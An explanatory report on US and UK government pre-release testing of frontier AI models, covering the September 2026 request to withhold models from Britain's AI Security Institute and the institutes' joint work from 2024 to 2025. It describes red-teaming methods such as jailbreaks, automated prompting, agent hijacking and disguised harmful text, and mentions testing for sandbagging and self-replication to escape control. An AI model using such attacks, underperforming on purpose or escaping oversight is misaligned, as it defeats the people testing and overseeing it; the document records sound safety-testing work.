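# The September 2026 White House request to withhold AI models from UK testers, and the US-UK testing partnership

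## How governments test AI models before release

In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. Politico first reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

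The request concerned pre-release testing (also called pre-deployment testing), in which an outside body examines a model before the developer makes it available to customers. Governments do this mainly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a report from the London defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes a model, which is the trained neural network itself, from a system, which is what customers use once the developer has added an interface, safety filters and other components. OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models are closed, meaning outsiders can reach them only through an interface the developer controls. The public has no such interface before launch, so a government that wants to test a model early has to ask the developer for one.

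### Getting access to an unreleased model

Developers can give testers different levels of access to a model. With the most basic access, a tester types prompts and reads the answers, as any customer would. Deeper access lets the tester train the model further or examine the calculations inside the network as it produces an answer. This allows better measurement, but it also gives a thief or saboteur more to work with, so developers have a reason to limit it.

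*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a paper by the AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what a government tester asks for. It dates from before February 2025, when the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute. AISI wanted the version that customers would get and a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions but lacks the usual training to refuse harmful ones. It also wanted to turn safeguards on and off, fine-tune the model (give it extra training on a particular kind of task), and talk regularly with the engineers who knew the model best.

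Testers may ask a company to remove a model's safeguards before a safety test. When a finished model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, they cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or the safeguards are blocking the answer. If it has the knowledge, someone who later finds a way around the refusal could obtain it. Testers can measure what the model is able to do with the safeguards off, and how hard it is to get at those abilities with them on. Readers of a test report need to know which of the two was measured. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for example, reports tests with the cyber safeguards disabled and warns that the results do not describe the models as the public uses them.

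American testers work similarly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements in May 2026 under which developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

Time is usually short. AISI's answer, as it described its pilot approach, was to test in tiers:

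- Light testing is automated. The tests take a few days, and one to two weeks once checking and reporting are included.
- Standard testing adds manual work, such as devising new attacks on the safeguards, and takes one to two weeks.
- Elevated testing brings in outside experts and sometimes trials with human volunteers. It can take several weeks.

A worrying result at one level triggers the next level. To save days, AISI designs its experiments and outlines its report before the model arrives. It has also considered doing most of the work on a "proxy", an earlier version similar enough to the one the developer will launch, but how similar it must be is still an open scientific question.

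Because of these durations, the order in which governments test has practical consequences. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that the US executive order of June 2026 on reviewing advanced models envisaged developers sharing a model with the government 30 days before its broader release. If each government's testers want several weeks and one group waits for the other to finish, 30 days will not be enough for both.

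### What the testers measure

AISI combines several testing techniques. Automated question sets take few resources and cover many topics, and another language model grades the answers against a rubric written by experts. In agent tests, the testers give the model software tools and a task with many steps. In red-teaming, specialists try by hand to get harmful output from the model. The slowest method is the human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search.

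**Cyber attacks.** Many of the agent tests here are "capture the flag" exercises, where the model must find a piece of data hidden in a target computer system. Cyber ranges, which are more demanding, are simulated computer networks used to test how far a model can carry an attack. One of AISI's ranges involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A newer range, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted way in, so the model must find its own.

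Test results depend heavily on how much computing power the testers can afford. AISI warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can understate a model's cyber abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

**Biological and chemical misuse.** Governments worry that a model could coach a novice through steps that used to need an expert. In an early exercise, AISI put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (AI Safety Institute, 2024) reports that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Such question sets measure a model's knowledge but give little evidence of whether a person could use it at a laboratory bench, which uplift studies are designed to test.

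**Behaviour without human direction.** Testers look for abilities that a model would need to escape human control, such as copying itself to other machines. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute also tests for "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms in an evaluation. A model that sandbagged successfully would make its results on every other test look falsely reassuring.

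To measure the strength of a model's safeguards, testers leave them on and try to break them. In a session that The New York Times watched in May 2026, four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe. AISI reports finding vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so the effort an attack takes is more informative than whether it succeeds. AISI found a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart in the expert time needed to break their safeguards for certain kinds of malicious request.

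AISI said in 2024 that its evaluations were not comprehensive and that it did not aim to declare any system "safe".

### Who sees the results before launch

AISI aims to report back to the developer before launch, while the developer can still make changes. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Xander Davies, who leads an AISI red team, told The New York Times. The developer decides whether to release the model, and AISI disclaims responsibility for that decision.

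The institute also shares some findings with other parts of the British government. It works with the national security agencies and keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies. It publishes a selection of its findings, leaving out proprietary and security-sensitive material.

AISI also wants developers to promise not to log its test questions, because a company that knew the questions could, even by accident, train its next model to pass. AISI itself limits information to named staff who need it, and gives a code name to each main AI company and each pre-release exercise. These precautions are relevant to the September request because the White House's stated reason was to make sure that US systems were secure before developers shared models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*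 (2026).

### The three offices

The **AI Security Institute (AISI)** is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched it in November 2023. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026. Its *About* page gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, and in October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

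Accounts differ on how much AISI learns beyond its tests. The institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained.

**CAISI**, AISI's American counterpart, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Its budget is much smaller than AISI's. Congress's last appropriation for NIST included $10 million for CAISI, according to a letter from House members, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) puts the figure at $11 million and proposes $28 million for fiscal year 2027. AISI's £66 million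 is about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used in May, or eight times CAISI's present budget.

The two also differ in purpose. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's focus areas, including spreading AI through the American economy, shaping the international environment in favour of American AI, and tracking competition with China. AISI says its job is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks. CAISI's aims give it an interest in which foreign governments see American models, and when.

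**ONCD**, the White House Office of the National Cyber Director, made the September request, according to Politico. It handles policy and deals with companies directly. In spring 2026 it met with technology firms and trade groups to discuss security concerns about advanced models, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). It also briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and others on the planned executive order, as Schwartz and Palazzolo reported in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release*.

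Neither testing institute can compel a developer to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) state in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK's AISI has no such legal power and that only legislation would change this. In the US, CAISI works through agreements that companies choose to sign, and the June order set up a "voluntary process" and ruled out turning it into a licensing regime. A bill from Rep. Lieu's office contains a section on CAISI but is not law. In October 2026 the administration's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, which is a different duty from submitting a model for testing.

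### Four kinds of instrument

Much of the argument over the September request depends on what kind of commitment each side had made, and press reports often confuse the different kinds.

A *memorandum of understanding* between governments records what they intend to do together. It normally creates no legally enforceable duties, and it does not bind companies because they are not parties to it. The relevant memorandum here is the US-UK one of April 2024 on AI safety testing.

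A *voluntary company agreement* is a deal between a developer and a testing institute on access to models. Officials use the term "memorandum of understanding" (MOU) for some of these agreements too. A spokesperson said in May 2026 that CAISI's partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

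The September 2026 request was an *informal request*, which has no legal force and which a company may decline. The White House had made another in June, when it asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, as Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

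A *binding order* carries legal penalties. Earlier in June the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic an export control directive, and the company withdrew its most advanced models. The government made its request to OpenAI only two weeks later. OpenAI had good reason to agree after seeing a competitor receive an order, so it is hard to treat the request as a simple favour.

The US government can legally block foreigners, including British testers, from accessing an American model, but neither government can legally require a developer to submit a model to AISI. British access therefore depends on companies agreeing to provide it and the US government allowing them to.

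### A key to the model names

Anthropic's Mythos and Fable are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos goes to a restricted set of organisations, and Fable is the general release. Their version numbers match, so Mythos 5 corresponds to Fable 5. Mythos 5.1 is the model Anthropic did not give to AISI in September 2026.

OpenAI's GPT-6 family includes Astra, Sol and Luna. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also used the name Sol, so the version number is needed to tell the two apart. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* includes a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, and AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol alongside two Astra models on Zero Energy.

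## The 2024 agreements and the first joint US-UK tests

British access to unreleased models began with a loosely worded promise from three AI companies. In May 2023 Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street and persuaded each of them to let British officials test new models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The next month Sunak told a London technology conference that the companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

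Nobody had yet worked out what that meant in practice. Officials first asked for the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. The companies would not consider it, because the weights were their most valuable property and other governments would want them too. Officials dropped the request once they realised they could test the models through a chat interface.

The two sides still had to settle who could watch the tests. The companies agreed not to log what AISI's testers did on their servers and not to make individual testers identify themselves. AISI agreed not to type classified information into the models. Its testers would instead ask about a harmless virus, reasoning that a model able to give detailed laboratory advice on that virus could do the same for a dangerous one. TIME reported that officials concluded that keeping the companies friendly was more important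 than pressing them, since AISI's work depended on their cooperation.

### The Bletchley statement

Sunak's government put testing on the agenda of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the summit, records what ten countries, the European Union and ten companies agreed on. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

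The wording is cautious. Participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models, and acknowledged that testing should happen before and after deployment. The governments set out what they "plan" to do. No company committed to giving a particular model to a particular government, or to doing so by a certain date.

The statement also covered which governments should test which models. Governments saw themselves as having an increasing role in making sure that outside testers examined frontier models "developed within their countries", in collaboration with other governments "as appropriate". Most of the leading developers were American, so this wording gave the US the main responsibility for their models. Countries where a model was only deployed remained responsible for protecting their own citizens, and the governments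 planned to share test results with them when they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". Britain could therefore expect to hear about American results, but it gained no right to test American models itself. However, the same document welcomed the creation of AISI and gave it the goal of being ready to assess the models due out in 2024, so the participants clearly expected British testers to have models to test.

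Sunak described the outcome in much stronger terms. In the UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, he called it a "historic agreement" and said that companies should not be left to "mark their own homework". Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said in the same release that the British and American institutes would work "in lockstep".

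By February 2024 some press accounts were describing the chair's statement as a firm commitment. China Daily, citing a Financial Times report, wrote that companies had signed voluntary commitments at the summit to submit their software to AISI's tests and potentially change it if AISI found faults. The chair's statement contains no such commitment. The companies' promise to Sunak earlier in 2023 comes closer, but it concerned access and did not oblige them to change anything.

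The Financial Times report described friction over the tests. Companies wanted to know how long testing would take and what would happen if AISI found a problem. People close to the companies pointed out that no law required them to change or delay a release because of AISI's findings, and they urged the institute to work faster. That month, AISI acknowledged that it could not test "all released models", according to a Guardian article that Faculty, a London AI company, reposted. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, warned that a backlog could build up if the government tried to test everything.

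Early access came slowly. By January 2025 AISI had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models before their launch, according to TIME. One was Google's Gemini Ultra, in which the testers found no significant new risks. It is hard to tell from this count how much developers were holding back, because AISI chose to test some models after release and there is no public list of the models it asked to see early.

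### The April 2024 memorandum

Raimondo and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, signed the US-UK memorandum on 1 April 2024. Donelan told MPs that it would let the two institutes "follow through on commitments made at the AI Safety Summit", according to the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024).

The British government published a summary of the main points, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). It lists five things that the institutes "intend to" do:

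- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including the methods, processes and infrastructure
- "perform at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model"
- do technical safety research together
- "explore personnel exchanges"
- share information across their activities, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts"

The two governments also meant to seek similar partnerships with other countries. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* gives much the same account in warmer language. It says the partnership would take effect immediately and let the institutes work together "seamlessly", and that the two countries would share "vital information" about the capabilities and risks of AI models.

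Two of the five points are limited in scope. The institutes promised a joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, so they could have kept this promise without testing an unreleased model together. They also committed to share information, but only where national law and contracts allowed it. A confidentiality clause in a developer's agreement with one institute, or an American export restriction, could stop that institute from passing on what it had learned.

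Neither government's published account of the memorandum includes a provision for access to models before release. The accounts also do not specify which institute should receive a model first, require either government to consult the other before restricting access, or place any duty on companies. Anyone arguing that the September 2026 request broke the memorandum has to rely on its general aims.

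Anthropic gave Britain's AISI the first version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before releasing it in June 2024. AISI tested the model and shared the results with its American counterpart, according to ITPro's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model puts the firm on a collision*. The American institute had not yet announced its own access agreement with Anthropic.

### The August 2024 company agreements

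That changed on 29 August 2024, when CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing* describes each as a memorandum of understanding that sets up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The agreements also covered joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described them as not legally binding.

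The announcement's only mention of Britain is that CAISI planned to give the two companies feedback on possible safety improvements "in close collaboration with its partners at the U.K. AI Safety Institute". It would be hard for AISI to contribute much without seeing the model or at least CAISI's results, but the announcement does not give AISI a right of access, and AISI had to arrange that with the companies itself. Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds* (2024) noted that Anthropic was already sharing some of its models with the British institute.

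NIST's announcement omits three details that became important later: a minimum number of days for testing, a definition of a "major" model, and any claim to exclusive or first access for the American side.

By the autumn of 2024, each institute had its own arrangement with the developers, and the April memorandum linked the two institutes. A joint test of an unreleased model needed all of these arrangements to work at once.

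### How the institutes divided the work

The first joint test was of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The second was of OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. In both cases the institutes gave the company their initial findings before the release and published a report afterwards. The Sonnet report came out on 19 November, in the same month that the international network of institutes launched, and the o1 report on 18 December. Both tests went beyond the April memorandum because neither model was publicly accessible at the time.

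The Sonnet tests were only partly joint. Each institute ran its own tests with its own tasks, and the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings, according to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as they were then known. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks and described the exercise as parallel testing.

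They also chose different kinds of material. CAISI mostly used public benchmarks, which other researchers can run again:

- Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from four professional-level competitions
- LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about practical biology research
- MLAgentBench, in which a model has to improve another machine-learning model

AISI relied more on private tasks, which outsiders had never seen. Of its 47 cyber challenges, 32 were private and 15 came from a public competition. Private tasks are less likely to be in a model's training data, but outsiders can't check them. Using both kinds of test let the institutes roughly check each other's results.

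Both institutes ran the models as agents in a simple loop. The testing software sent the model its task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model proposed a command, the software ran it inside an isolated computer environment, and the output went into the next prompt. On Cybench this continued until the model found the answer or had used 100 messages. CAISI built its cyber agents on Inspect, the open-source testing software that AISI had launched in May 2024, so by this point the memorandum's "shared approach" included shared software.

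Other parts of each government also helped. The Home Office advised AISI on a private set of harmful requests that AISI used to test Sonnet's safeguards. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped CAISI with the cyber tests of o1, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

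The table gives the main scores from the two reports. Each cyber test score is the share of tasks the model solved at least once in ten attempts.

| Test | Run by | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 challenges | CAISI | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber tasks, "technical non-expert" level | AISI | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
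| Cyber tasks, "apprentice" level | AISI | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models, 9 tasks | CAISI | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | AISI | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | AISI | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The Sonnet exercise covered biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. The institutes compared the new model with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o, although not every test included all three.

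In biology, CAISI used 1,166 questions from five of LAB-Bench's eight question sets. The model did worse than human experts on laboratory protocols, cloning DNA and reading scientific figures, and matched them on reading tables. It did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but only when CAISI gave it software tools for handling sequences. Testing without the tools would have missed this ability, and real users often have access to similar tools. AISI also tested biology but did not publish its findings, so only CAISI's biology results are public.

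AISI graded its cyber tasks by the level of human skill they required. A "technical non-expert" is someone like a software engineer with little security knowledge, and an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional security experience. Sonnet completed most of the non-expert tasks and about a third of the apprentice ones. AISI then gave the model hints on some of the tasks it had failed, to see how much human help it needed. In a harder task with three vulnerabilities, the model consistently found two, but it showed no sign of being able to exploit the cryptographic flaw at the core of the task, even with extra hints.

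Both institutes got past the new model's safeguards using existing jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals). AISI reused, unchanged, a jailbreak it had developed against the earlier Sonnet. The new model complied with 77.8% of harmful requests from a public collection on the first try, and with 97.8% within five tries. A simple template for attacking agents raised compliance on a set of harmful multi-step tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%. The new model resisted one other public attack better than its predecessor, complying with 19% of requests over 20 tries, compared with 53% for the older model. CAISI used publicly available jailbreaks and got the model to comply with most harmful requests in every category it tested. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* noted that this was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems.

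Anthropic released the model after receiving the initial findings. Its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirmed that the two institutes had tested the model. Outsiders cannot easily judge what difference the testing made because AISI, according to TIME, often does not disclose whether a company acted on its findings.

### OpenAI's o1

The o1 exercise covered three domains but not safeguards. The version the institutes received lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release, so its refusals would have been a poor guide to those of the finished product. The institutes compared o1 with GPT-4o, o1-preview and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

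The early version also had trouble using tools and formatting its output. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that they changed their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. Some problems probably remained. On one set of tasks, in which the model has to detect that a tool is faulty, o1 succeeded 24% of the time and the older o1-preview 73%. The institutes warned that a version better suited to using tools might do better on many of the tests. In general, testers who get a model earlier before its release have more time to test it, but it may be less like the version customers will use.

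o1 did about as well as existing models on most tests, with one exception. On Cybench it solved every challenge that any of the comparison models solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. In biology, where AISI again published nothing, o1 matched human experts on reading tables and fell short of them on most other question sets. It did reach the experts' level on 33 questions about cloning DNA when CAISI gave it tools and took its most frequent answer over 20 attempts. OpenAI acknowledged in its own safety report on o1 that the two institutes had run tests, but left the results out.

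### How much weight the scores can bear

The o1 report included the upgraded Sonnet again as a comparison model, and the changes in Sonnet's scores show how unstable these numbers were. Its score on improving machine-learning models fell from 57% in November to 49% in December, after CAISI changed the limits on messages and running time. Its score on AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from 36% to 46%, but there were only 13 or 14 tasks at that level, so solving one more would raise the score by seven or eight percentage points. The report also gives inconsistent figures for o1's own result on those tasks, with 46% in a summary and 36% in the detailed section. NIST's overview gives 36%, the figure in the table above.

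Both reports mention only "a limited period of access", without giving its length in days. In that time, staff ran a practice set of tasks, fixed faults in their own setup and ran the full tests. For o1, they then had to make more fixes and run everything again. US AISI and UK AISI wrote that time constraints prevented an estimate of the upper limit of o1's abilities. They expected real users to find ways of getting better performance from both models. The testers also spent far less on each task than it would have cost to pay a person to do it, which is another reason to think the scores understated the models' abilities.

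The institutes told readers in both reports not to take the results as a sign of whether a model was safe or fit for release. They called their findings preliminary and the comparisons between models unreliable.

The scores are now out of date as a measure of what AI can do. No model in either exercise solved any of the 16 Cybench challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. By 2026 AISI had moved on to testing models on cyber ranges.

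The two exercises showed that a British and an American institute could test the same unreleased model and report to its developer in time for the launch. They happened because both governments and both companies wanted them, and none of the published texts required any of them to do it again. Meanwhile, the Biden administration was giving the American institute a larger role. In October 2024 it told CAISI to test new frontier models and to work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations. In January 2025 TIME suggested that CAISI might be better placed than AISI to take the lead, by securing "unilateral access" to the most powerful models "should it come to that".

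## How joint testing changed in 2025

The British and American governments each renamed their institute in the first half of 2025 and rewrote its stated purpose.

### AISI becomes a security institute

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He wanted it to reflect a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025). The institute gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The government said AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

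Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told Fortune (2025) that a "more pared back approach" could leave unaddressed a range of harms that the government had promised to tackle through the institute. Kyle was mostly right about pre-release testing, since neither of the 2024 joint exercises had tested for bias.

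Ten days later the government told Parliament that AISI would take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed" and would share its research with allies (Parallel Parliament, 2025). This was a wider role than the Bletchley statement had given Britain, but Britain still depended on the goodwill of American developers.

Britain was also looking to AI companies for economic growth. On the day it renamed AISI, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and scientific research, and said it wanted similar agreements with other leading companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised that the company would keep working closely with AISI to evaluate models.

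### CAISI's new mandate

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced the American change on 3 June 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and stayed inside NIST. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives CAISI six tasks:

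- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards
- sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons
- assess American and adversaries' AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition
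- look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' systems
- coordinate evaluations with other parts of the government, including the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies
- represent US interests abroad, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments"

Lutnick also made CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and joint research, so developers knew which office in Washington to approach with a new model. This role gave CAISI no authority over developers' dealings with other governments, and Lutnick did not mention AISI or any other foreign partner in the statement.

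The task concerning foreign regulation put CAISI in an awkward position. It had a duty to resist British online rules that American officials were trying to change, while also testing models with AISI, which is part of the British government. AISI's own tests are voluntary for companies, so it would be hard to call them burdensome regulation.

Much of the old institute's work carried on. MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. CAISI's work that summer supports this reading.

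### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes. The 2024 reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 had mostly covered what the models could do. The new accounts mostly describe how testers got past defences and how the companies repaired them.

CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's product for using websites and software on a customer's behalf. Early access helped CAISI understand how the system was built, but it attacked the version OpenAI had already released. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where that user had logged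 in.

CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's security design made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and this attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Customers were already using the product by then, so OpenAI's own testing and CAISI's early look had not been enough to catch the problem before release.

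AISI's project with OpenAI was about biological misuse. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave AISI:

- prototypes of its safeguards
- helpful-only versions of its models
- its internal policies on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the monitoring models that check conversations for dangerous content

OpenAI also turned off some protections during the tests, along with the system that bans users who break the rules. AISI had asked developers for much of this in its earlier paper on evaluations, although OpenAI did not mention letting AISI fine-tune the models.

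AISI repeatedly attacked a prototype, and OpenAI strengthened it after each round. The two teams met roughly once a week. AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work for many different harmful requests, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by changing the product, enforcing its policies more strictly, and retraining some of its classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous content. It also closed gaps that had let harmful material in or out unchecked.

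OpenAI said AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. AISI could still find universal attacks near the end of the work, but developing one took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. An ordinary user would probably have lost their account before succeeding.

Anthropic asked both institutes to test its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that each institute tested several versions on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and that testing continued afterwards. Testers received versions of the models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it as Anthropic added defences. They could also see the classifiers' scores as they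 worked, so they could judge how close an attempt had come to succeeding.

The testers got past early versions of Anthropic's safeguards with hidden instructions and various ways of disguising harmful text. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually, but it restructured the safeguards to stop one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have left related attacks open. The testers also built a system that improved attacks automatically. When Anthropic published its account of the testing, it was still using one of the system's results to strengthen the classifiers.

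Both companies had an interest in presenting the work as a success. They chose what to disclose, and neither published attack success rates from before and after the fixes, so outsiders cannot tell how much the defences improved. The institutes did support the companies' general account. The AI Security Institute confirmed in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that both companies had given it in-depth access, including to non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

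It is less clear how closely the two institutes worked together. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes CAISI's evaluations as "completed in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute". However, OpenAI described two separate projects on different subjects, and Anthropic mostly credited "government red-teamers" without saying which institute found what. The institutes seem to have divided the work much as they did in 2024, when each ran its own tests.

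OpenAI concluded that ongoing collaboration could be more valuable than one-off tests before a launch. If so, a tester with continuous access loses much less by missing a single release date than it does if the company cuts off access during development. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* made a similar point about Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, noting that a review after launch can still find problems but comes too late to change the safeguards before anyone uses the model.

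### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

AISI had already missed at least one important launch by then. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and offered it to all its free users within days. In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, the campaign group PauseAI called it arguably the most capable model any company had yet released.

Google published no safety information with the model. It released a short model card, a document describing the model and its testing, 22 days later. On 28 April it added a fuller report that mentioned outside testers but did not name them. Google had given AISI earlier Gemini models, but it did not answer when Fortune (2025) asked in April whether AISI or its American counterpart had tested this one.

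In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments it had signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Companies that signed the commitments had promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks and to explain whether outside bodies, such as government institutes, were involved in testing. The parliamentarians called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

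Google DeepMind replied that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after the release on 25 March, although its reply could easily be read to mean that AISI had tested the model before release. Google is the only source for this timing, but it had no obvious reason to invent an admission that was awkward while parliamentarians were accusing it of bad faith.

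Google defended itself by saying that the March version was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, said that the company had already run its own safety tests and would publish a model card when the model was ready for full production. Google did not say when AISI received the model. If AISI got it before the final version came out, Google could call the testing pre-release by its own definition. The signatories rejected that definition and asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it. Their definition fits the purpose of pre-release testing better, because someone seeking help with a weapon can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one.

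The Seoul commitments were about disclosure, so Google did not necessarily break them by giving AISI the model late. Google's silence about who had tested the model is a stronger ground for complaint. Late access conflicts more directly with the promise of early access that Sunak announced in 2023, but that promise was too vague to establish whether Google broke it.

Google had already launched a major model before AISI had seen it, 18 months before the September 2026 request, but no report suggests that the US government played any part in Google's decision. AISI received the model later.

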